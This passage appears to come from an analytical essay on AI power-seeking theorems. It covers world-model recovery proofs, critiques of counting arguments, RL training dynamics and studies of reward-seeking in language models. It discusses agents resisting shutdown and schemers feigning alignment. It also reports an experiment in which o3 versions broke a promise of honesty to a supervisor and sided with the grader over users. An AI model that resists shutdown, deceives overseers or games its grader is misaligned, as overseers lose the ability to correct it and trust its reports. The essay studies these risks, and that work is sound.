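Their environments are MDPs without rewards. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, on the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also be to complete any one of several sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

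The agent needn't be optimal. Richens and colleagues assume only a limit on its failure rate, δ (delta):

probability that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any policy could give

This has to hold for every goal up to some depth n. An agent with δ = 0.5 might succeed only half as often as the best possible agent.

The proof shows how an observer could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. The observer wants to find this number but can only set the agent goals and watch its choices. The observer asks the agent either to press button a and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press button b and then have it open more than k times.

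Pressing a button only commits the agent to one of the two goals and doesn't affect the door. The agent then has to make ten pushes whichever goal it chose, so its first move shows which result it is better placed to achieve.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
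| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches sides at k = 3. An observer who sees this can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the agent would switch at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other. In the table, this allows a wrong choice at k = 2 or k = 3, so the agent might switch at 2, 3 or 4. The paper's estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of pushes, which gives 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. With 100 pushes, the estimate would be between 0.275 and 0.315. Even a rather unreliable agent's behaviour therefore reveals the probability quite accurately if the agent can handle long goals.

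In general, Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability p, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, since each push adds two steps and the button adds one. For the stiff door and δ = 0.5, the error is then guaranteed to be at most 0.20, or at most 0.065 with 100 pushes. The observer can build a complete map by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

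Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the recovery method, which needs easier goals, on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

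However, these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, even an imperfect agent. Only the theorem addresses whether an agent trained without an explicit model would end up with one.

### Agents and environments outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, even optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to give the desired result, but not how likely that is. If one way of pushing the door works with probability 0.3 and another with 0.2, it picks the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8.

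It also doesn't cover an agent with a single task, because the proof works by changing the goal and seeing what the agent does. The robot in the hall has one goal and two instructions, so there is no other goal to change to. Most of the simple agents people use to show that power-seeking needs no understanding also have a single task.

Even for general agents, the guaranteed map is incomplete. In the ten-push test, an optimal agent chooses "at most 0" whenever the door opens less than about 6.7% of the time, so the observer's procedure estimates all such probabilities as zero. With 100 pushes, the threshold is still about 0.7%. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited competence needn't learn about unlikely transitions. If operators rarely press an off switch, an otherwise capable agent might never learn what happens when they do.

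Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that any suboptimal agent that chooses deterministically, using only its current state and goal, will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are deep enough. They therefore test competence one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend on a single transition, with a failure rate below one half, its behaviour determines an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if the agent is completely wrong about the rest of the environment.

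They argue that success often depends on a few crucial steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that mistakes elsewhere may not matter. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment we already know.

Applying these results to shutdown raises a more basic problem. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and Lu and colleagues make a similar assumption, but nothing leads out of a permanent off state. The recovery method would require the agent to press its off switch ten times and see how often it turned off, which is impossible if the switch works the first time. So these results don't apply to worlds with the irreversible choices that make the power-seeking theorems interesting.

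This is probably a limit of the proof and not a sign that agents can handle off switches without information about them. An observer could give the agent a single choice between pressing the switch to turn itself off and trying for another event whose probability the observer knows. By varying the second option, the observer could infer the probability that the agent implicitly assigns to the switch working. But nobody has proved a theorem of this kind for permanent shutdown in the goal-based setting, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* requires a different competence, coping with changes to the environment.

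### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and the observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point where the agent starts to choose "at most k" more often than "more than k". The estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent, but it still approaches the truth as the goals get longer.

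Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for simpler goals with only two alternatives. Suppose an agent would rather aim for three failed pushes in a row than for one successful push, but would rather aim for one successful push than for four failed pushes in a row. If it chooses optimally, each push opens the door with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, and even when every state looks the same. This is because the test goals don't require the agent to navigate. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times. It only has to choose correctly between the two buttons, which requires knowing how often the door opens.

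Whether an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities depends on how its goals are stated. In the proof, goals refer to what actually happens, including things the agent can't see, so the agent could achieve a goal without ever finding out. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the transition probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases, and notes that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

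In practice, training usually rewards results that someone can observe, so the second version may be more realistic. If so, partial observability weakens the case that a capable agent must accurately model the whole environment, though the agent would still need to predict its own observations to do well on varied goals.

### Whether power-seeking requires a world model

The power-seeking theorems don't require the agent to have a world model, but they do require something to connect the agent's choice to the outcome it chooses, and this connection depends on accurate information about the environment. If the agent has one goal in one unchanging environment, that information can stay with its designer or in its training process. Ngo's "cheat sheet" is a fair description of this case, where the argument for power-seeking without understanding is soundest.

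The results of Richens and colleagues make it much less plausible that only the designers have the knowledge when an agent can achieve many different goals over many steps. Such an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. The systems that worry Carlsmith are general in this way, so they would probably have information about what shutdown does, subject to the gaps above.

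But having the information isn't the same as using an internal model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In principle, Blockhead, a table that lists the right action for every goal and history, could satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the door's probability from the table's entries, although no part of the table stands for that probability.

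Real agents can't be tables of this size. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and a world with four states and two actions already has more than 2^65,536 at depth 2. An agent that handles most of them must have some compact way to generate its answers, and an internal model is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect an internal model, but it doesn't prove there is one, and the model may not look like a separate component. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. On Zhu's account, a system can learn a policy without an explicit world model, but to act effectively it often has to capture relevant parts of the environment implicitly.

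### Whether a world model represents power

A world model of this kind lists what each action leads to. The robot's model would include the fact that pressing the switch leads to the off state and that every action taken there leads back to it. It wouldn't include the fact that the workshop has more POWER than the off state, because POWER depends on an average over many reward functions.

Power is an average over reward functions, so anyone with an accurate model of the environment can calculate it once they have chosen which reward functions to include. A general agent therefore encodes the information needed to calculate power, but it has no reason to do the calculation if it already knows its goal.

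By contrast, an agent that had to move before it learned its goal would have to estimate something very close to POWER and act on the estimate. Suppose that the robot must leave the hall now, that it will then receive a randomly chosen reward function, and that every state has the same reward on average. Its best move is to the state with the most POWER, since POWER measures how well it can expect to do once it has its goal. Developers who train one system for many tasks, and let it prepare before they assign one, could create mild pressure to make this kind of estimate.

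The power-seeking theorems don't describe such an agent, because each reward function in an orbit belongs to an agent that has that goal from the start. On Turner's later reading, the agent has internal goals and represents much about the world in its own concepts, but power needn't be one of those concepts, just as it wasn't for the grid robot that had its own planner.

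## What "most goals" means and whether the count predicts behaviour

The theorems count how many members of a goal's orbit favour each choice. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which every reshuffled version of a goal has one vote. They acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others. They write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But we do have prior information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues add that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.

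So the theorems alone don't give the probability that an agent will avoid shutdown, which also depends on how likely each goal in the orbit is.

### From a count to a probability

Call a goal that makes switching off the best choice a shutdown goal. If a decision procedure is n-fold retargetable, each shutdown goal has n counterparts of its own that favour staying on. Now suppose that whatever gives an agent its goal is at most c times as likely to produce a shutdown goal as any one of its counterparts. Then

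probability of a shutdown goal ≤ c/(c + n)

With equal weights, c is 1 and the bound is 1/(n + 1), as in the theorems. For a far-sighted robot in the hall, n is 2, because it can settle in the workshop or the garden instead of switching off. The probability of a shutdown goal is therefore at most one third with equal weights. If designers make each shutdown goal ten times as likely as each of its counterparts, the bound rises to 10/12.

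A larger n takes a larger c to overcome. Turner and Tadepalli guessed that in Pac-Man one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal. Even if designers made each of those functions a hundred thousand times likelier than its counterparts, they would still produce one at most 9% of the time. The theorems give n, but c depends on how people build and train the agent.

The count is also more useful for predicting what many agents will do than what one will do. Suppose 300 developers each draw a goal at random from the robot's orbit. About 200 of their robots will enter the workshop, and someone planning for all 300 can use this figure without knowing any robot's goal. But someone who knows a particular robot's goal can work out what it will do without the count. For a single robot with an unknown goal, two thirds is a sensible estimate only if its goal came from something like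 a random draw.

### Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent

Thorstad argues this point with the eight-room example. Suppose an agent values being off at 3, each of the two left-hand rooms at 2, each of the two right-hand rooms at 1, and the start and the two entrances at 0. It will switch itself off. Swapping the value of the off state with that of a right-hand room makes the agent go right, and swapping it with that of a left-hand room makes the agent go left.

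Reshuffling this goal gives 1,680 distinct versions. For an agent that maximises average reward, 321 of them make shutdown the best choice, 1,210 favour staying on and 149 are ties. Thorstad accepts that most versions favour staying on, but objects that reshuffling is "motivationally inert". The agent maximises its own values, and facts about other versions of them don't influence what it does.

Thorstad thinks the most natural way to rescue the argument is to say that this agent was lucky. With slightly different design or training, it could easily have ended up with one of the other versions, so if people train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies with a human example. Suppose you can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes,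 18 make a crime the best choice. But it doesn't follow that you could easily have been a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would enlarge the majority without making you any more dangerous.

People may be a misleading comparison, because we know much more about how they come to care about others than about how an AI would. But if that difference matters, the argument depends on how agents acquire their values. In the old lady's case c is enormous, since upbringing and human nature make decent values far likelier than their reshuffled versions. Thorstad expects something similar for an intelligent AI that can learn values and whose designers train it in reasonably well-chosen environments. The theorems provide no evidence for or against that expectation, because they don't model learning.

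*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, calls this problem designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment, and anyone who thinks good judgment will be too difficult has to argue for that separately. This seems right, though "some judgment" is too weak when n is large, because the designers' judgment then has to be good enough to outweigh a million counterparts, which takes more than good intentions.

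### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the majority is easy to reverse by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, so the 2021 theorems imply that most goals favour entering it.

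Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma for the theorems' supporters. If they accept the result, the threat isn't durable, since developers could avoid it by telling their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, they give up the kind of counting behind the original result. An agent that values a thousand states alike treats them as one, so the number of states no longer predicts what it will do.

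The robot's hall is small enough to test both sides of the dilemma. Suppose an eight-state Dreamland replaces the off state, and the robot cares only about its long-run reward and assigns a different value to each place it can distinguish.

| What the robot's goals can tell apart | Places outside Dreamland | Places in Dreamland | Share of goals that favour staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 2 | 8 | 1/5 |
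| The workshop, the garden, and Dreamland as a whole | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only whether it is in Dreamland | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Every state, if the robot can also count sheep in eight ways in the workshop and in the garden | 16 | 8 | 2/3 |

The last row suggests a reply to the first side of the dilemma. In the real world, an agent that stays out of Dreamland can usually run the same harmless processes on an ordinary computer, and do other things as well. Anything developers put into Dreamland is probably available outside it too. So building a Dreamland would not be an easy fix for agents with arbitrary goals, because it would have to offer more than everything an active agent could do outside it.

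The second row suggests a reply to the other side. Goals such as fetching coffee or curing diseases concern the outside world, so an agent could value all the Dreamland states equally and still care about differences outside. Counting goals then still favours staying out. But this reply assumes that goals are usually about the outside world, and the third row shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Which option most goals favour depends on both the layout of the environment and the distinctions that the agent's goals make, as it did for the chatbot whose states recorded every text it had produced.

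### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then works out which choices those desires would favour. An agent's desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. The average is the same for every outcome, values above and below it are equally likely, and knowing how much the agent values one outcome doesn't help predict how much it values the others.

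In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. A bias appears only when there are more options or later choices. Gallow finds three biases, two of which can favour opposite choices.

The agent tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An option's expected value averages over its possible results, so an option with many of them rarely has a very high or very low value. The best of several options usually has a very high value. Suppose the robot can switch off or enter a region where it chooses between two rooms, and the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve. If all three options have certain results, switching off is best one time in three. If each room instead leads to one of four outcomes of its own with equal probability, switching off is best about 40% of the time, because the unpredictable results make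 the extra options less valuable.

A bias towards choices that leave less to chance doesn't favour most of the behaviours on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily predict what it will choose after enhancing its own intelligence, so enhancement may leave more to chance. For a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying.

The agent also tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. Suppose each day brings a different prize, and the agent can either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. It will usually wait on the first day, for the same reason that most goals favoured moving on from the first of the five states in a row. In that example, moving on brought the agent closer to shutdown, so a preference for later choices isn't the same as a preference for survival.

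Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, choose again. If there are up to ten rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any plan, it plays at least once with probability 10/11 and survives the game with probability 47%. These probabilities assume that the agent's desires can distinguish surviving after three rounds from surviving after four. An agent that cared only about whether it was alive or dead would take the safe option immediately half of the time, and play as long as it could the other half.

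The third bias is towards the agent keeping its own desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will make it pick the first. Keeping them gives it the better of two random values, and changing them gives it a third. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three. Gallow thinks this is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

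Gallow warns against reading too much into any of these biases. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is still very unlikely to choose 500,000,000. Likewise, an agent could be more inclined to eliminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. The size of each bias also depends on which decisions a superintelligence would face, and Gallow makes no claim about that.

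### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how random goals arise: every reshuffled version of a goal is as likely as any other, no goal is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. This is roughly the equal-weight assumption behind the theorems, and Tarsney proves that it can't settle every choice.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control. If there are four possible outcomes, the first lets it rule out any one, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

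| Agent | Values of the four outcomes | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Evenly spaced values | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An easy-to-please agent wants protection from its one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Reshuffling a goal changes which outcome this is but not which kind of control the agent prefers, so all four versions of a goal favour the same kind. Even when every version of a goal is equally likely, the prediction therefore depends on which orbit the goal belongs to. Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can both rank all possible situations and predict which one a randomly generated agent is likelier to choose.

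Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in the table could get a value of 1 from absolute power, so none would prefer either kind of limited control to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since small changes in what an agent can do only slightly change the value it can expect.

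How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with an outcome it values at 0. The hard-to-please agent can expect 1/2 without trying, so it would accept up to a 50% chance of failure. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1 by ruling out its bad outcome, so it would accept no risk.

Tarsney acknowledges that agents may decline absolute power if their prospects are already good or if seeking it has large downsides. When many agents compete and none can hope for absolute power, knowing that power is generally useful may be little help in predicting what they will do. Tarsney also does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals. They might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

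### Counting neural networks

Gallow and Tarsney ask what would follow if goals were random, but whether training resembles a random draw depends on how training works. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the reasoning, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is mostly about how often we have such a reason.

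Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise an argument of this form in Carlsmith's work on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The argument is that training is likely to produce schemers because many goals could motivate a schemer and only a few would suit an honest system. Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise.

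One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions answer all 992 correctly, and only one of them also gets every other problem right. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly get nearly every new problem wrong, but in practice such networks do learn to add.

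Networks can represent the bad functions, so training does have to avoid them. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. They found solutions that were nearly perfect on the training examples and close to chance on the others. Ordinary training started among many such bad solutions but reached a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

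Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating each face of a die as equally likely works, but treating each orientation as equally likely implies that dice should often come to rest on a corner. The Dreamland table has the same problem because the majority changes with how one groups the states.

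Turner took up the criticism in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), arguing that counting functions is almost no evidence that large language models will become schemers if developers only pretrain them and then lightly adjust them using human feedback. In a footnote, Turner calls the two power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments". Turner also regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems because of a mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. The memo sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. In the discussion below it, Turner agreed that training a system for agency over a long period could be a very bad idea.

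The memo's criticism applies to inferences from the theorems, not to their proofs. How well its addition example fits those inferences depends on what the reshuffled goal is. If it is the reward function that developers choose for training, the relevant probabilities concern people's choices, and the behaviour of neural networks on addition problems is no guide to them. If it is an internal goal that the network acquires, as in Turner's later reading of the theorems, training selects the goal much as it selects a function for adding numbers. In that case the analogy is close and damages the inferences, because the wrong addition functions outnumbered the right one by far more than a million to one and training still produced a good one.

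But the example doesn't show that training selects goals people would like. Training may favour a rule for addition because it fits the pattern in the training problems. An agent's training might contain no pattern that settles how it should respond to an off switch in an unfamiliar situation, because several goals could fit that training equally well. So the example shows that a large majority can be a poor guide to what training produces, but not which minority training will favour.

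Belrose and Pope have a further objection to counting internal goals. They doubt that a network has a separate goal that could be replaced without changing its abilities. If they are right, reshuffling a trained network's goal may have no clear meaning, because its competence and its aims are parts of the same learned behaviour.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

In discussions of both essays, defenders of counting arguments replied that functions should not all count equally. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but argued that one should instead count the network's parameter settings, or computer programs with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Either approach gives a simple function more weight because there are more ways to implement it.

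Suppose every function is encoded as a string of 20 bits. A function that needs only 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 strings implement it. One that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so 32 strings do. A string picked at random is therefore 128 times as likely to implement the simpler function. This explains why networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is much shorter than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers. On this view, counting goals is legitimate as long as one weights them properly.

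The reply protects counting arguments from the addition example, but it makes the theorems' majorities much less secure. Suppose a robot can settle in any of 1,024 rooms or switch itself off, and each possible goal is to be in one particular place. With equal weights, 1,024 of the 1,025 goals favour staying on. Suppose instead that a goal's weight halves for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the off state is listed as one more place, every goal takes the same number of bits and the ratio doesn't change. But if "be off" has a short description, and picking out a room takes ten more bits, each room goal has 1/1,024 of the weight of the shutdown goal. The room goals together then weigh the same as the shutdown goal, so a goal drawn with these weights is equally likely to favour staying on or shutting down.

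In general, picking out one of n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, which can reduce the swapped goal's weight by a factor of about n. In the worst case this cancels the advantage of having n counterparts, so the pairing argument alone guarantees no better than roughly even odds. The true odds may be much higher, since there is no obvious reason for a goal about being off to be simpler to describe than one about the outside world.

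Which case applies depends on what is simple for the training process. Belrose and Pope observe that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely". Using simplicity as evidence would therefore require knowing what training favours. Turner argues that Hubinger's count over parameter settings likewise requires an estimate of how much of a network's parameter space leads to each kind of behaviour. Turner thinks nobody understands that space well enough to make the estimate, and reports that Hubinger agrees.

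## Whether trained policies meet the theorems' conditions

The theorems describe a trained policy only if the process that produced it resembles the decision procedures in the proofs. The policy can earn close to the maximum possible reward, as the 2021 theorems assume. Otherwise, the training process has to be retargetable over outcomes, so that reshuffling the reward function moves the trained policy away from shutdown and towards something else. In both cases, the agent has to explore enough to find the outcomes that staying on makes available. Its behaviour also has to keep tracking the reward function, or some goal it picked up in training, in situations that training didn't include. Those situations matter most, because developers who saw an agent resist shutdown in training would presumably correct it.

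Exploration is the easiest of these conditions to make precise. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average level changes between generations based on how closely the trait correlates with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In one experiment, reward depended only on an action's quality, and the experimenters gave some actions a trait that correlated with quality but earned no reward itself. The equation tracked the trait's level closely. When no action displayed the trait, its level could neither rise nor fall.

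Training can't reinforce disabling off switches if the agent never tries an action that disables one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives, arguing that reward can strengthen only the motives that come up during exploration.

### Why convergence proofs stop at tables

The hope that trained agents will be nearly optimal rests partly on proofs that certain learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action and acts well afterwards. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

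Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α sets the size of the step. The table converges to the true values if there are finitely many states, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof works because each update moves an entry towards a target in which the errors of other entries are multiplied by γ. Since γ is below 1, the largest error in the table tends to shrink.

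A neural network doesn't have separate entries. All its estimates depend on the same parameters, so correcting one estimate changes others, and errors no longer have to shrink. A textbook example needs only one parameter, w. Suppose the network estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next state as 2w, and no reward ever arrives, so both values should be 0. If the training data include only the step from the first state to the second, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 each update changes w to

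w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 updates the estimate is about 2,200 times its starting size. With a table, the second state's entry would not change, so the first entry would settle at 0.9 times the second.

*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other reasons why training large networks this way is unstable. The agent's policy determines what data it sees, so every update changes the data for the next one. The network also learns from targets that are themselves estimates, so errors compound, especially when rewards are rare or late. The policy can collapse, or the value estimates can grow without limit.

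Networks often perform very well despite this, but the evidence is their measured performance, not a proof. When training stops also matters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that networks move in stages from simple policies with high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best possible total reward, to complex policies with low regret. In gridworld experiments, regret dropped in sharp steps as complexity rose, as predicted. A policy from an early stage could be so simple that it does much the same thing whatever the reward function.

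### Stopping before the limit

The robot in the hall shows what Turner and Tadepalli have in mind when they conjecture that a power-seeking tendency in the limit already appears after some finite time. Value iteration starts by estimating every state's value as 0, then repeatedly sweeps through the states and recalculates each estimate from the last set. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the off state's estimate after two sweeps is 3.8 and the workshop's is 3.7, so the robot would press the switch. After three sweeps the estimates are 5.42 and 6.13, and it would enter the workshop. Across all 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the majority appears gradually:

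| Sweeps | Assignments that favour entering | Assignments that favour switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 16 | 8 |

The conjecture is false in general without its proviso about "rather mild conditions". Suppose that after t ≥ 2 steps a training process chooses shutdown with probability 1/2 + 1/t and survival otherwise, whatever the reward function. In the limit the two are equally likely, which meets the theorem's definition of a tendency to survive. But after any finite number of steps, shutdown is more likely. Turner and Tadepalli don't say which conditions would rule such cases out.

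They also expect the effect of a random starting point to disappear in the limit. Real training ends well before that, and often starts from a network that already strongly favours some actions. Suppose a policy starts out choosing the off state 90% of the time and each of two rooms 5% of the time. Suppose also that training multiplies each option's weight by e^(kr), where r is its reward and k is the amount of training, as an idealised policy-gradient method does. There are six ways to give the three options rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Until k reaches about 1.3, the policy is more likely to switch off than to stay on under all six. Between 1.3 and 2.9, it favours staying on under two of them. It favours staying on under four, as the theorem would lead one to expect, only when k is above 2.9.

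The starting point eventually stops mattering here, because the rewards differ. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines cases where two behaviours earn the same reward, and where training can amplify whichever one the model began with. If the reward is the same however an agent responds to an off switch, that response would likewise depend on the starting point.

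### Reward as a training signal

Even a perfectly retargetable training process might not produce agents that pursue reward. Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The simplest policy-gradient method changes a network's parameters after each action a in state s by

α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the total reward that followed, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability fastest. Reward enters only as a multiplier. A high total strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation need not refer to reward at all.

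Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, relays one of Turner's examples, a robot that collects trash. Training might give it a computation that amounts to "if the trash detector is active near the centre of the visual field, grab". Such a robot would keep grabbing trash after someone disconnected its reward.

This weakens the link between the theorems and trained agents. The theorems count reward functions, but if reward functions only shape a policy, we can't infer from the count what the policy will pursue elsewhere. In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of the post that had presented the 2021 results to AI safety researchers. Turner still considers the post's narrow technical claims correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In the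 warning, Turner describes the 2022 paper as more realistic, but by 2024 Turner had dismissed both.

Turner argues that reward doesn't *necessarily* become an agent's goal, which leaves open how often it does. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would get high reward and acting on the answer. In a well-known case of reward-hacking without reward-seeking, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of reward, much as the grid robot reached power with no concept of power.

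### Models that learn to please the grader

There is now evidence of reward-seeking in large language models as well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, start from Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

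To test whether a model's choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards, researchers train two copies of the model further on invented documents. One copy's documents imply that the grader rewards one thing, and the other's imply the opposite. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their choices. They don't state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or realise that it was taking a test.

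The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
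|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choice depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. On 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its response to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible. In a separate experiment, a model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

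In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. A single attempt on one model is weak evidence against the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may not always have this effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers one theoretical reason for the difference. It sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100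 episodes, but working out what the grader rewards could earn it in all 10,000.

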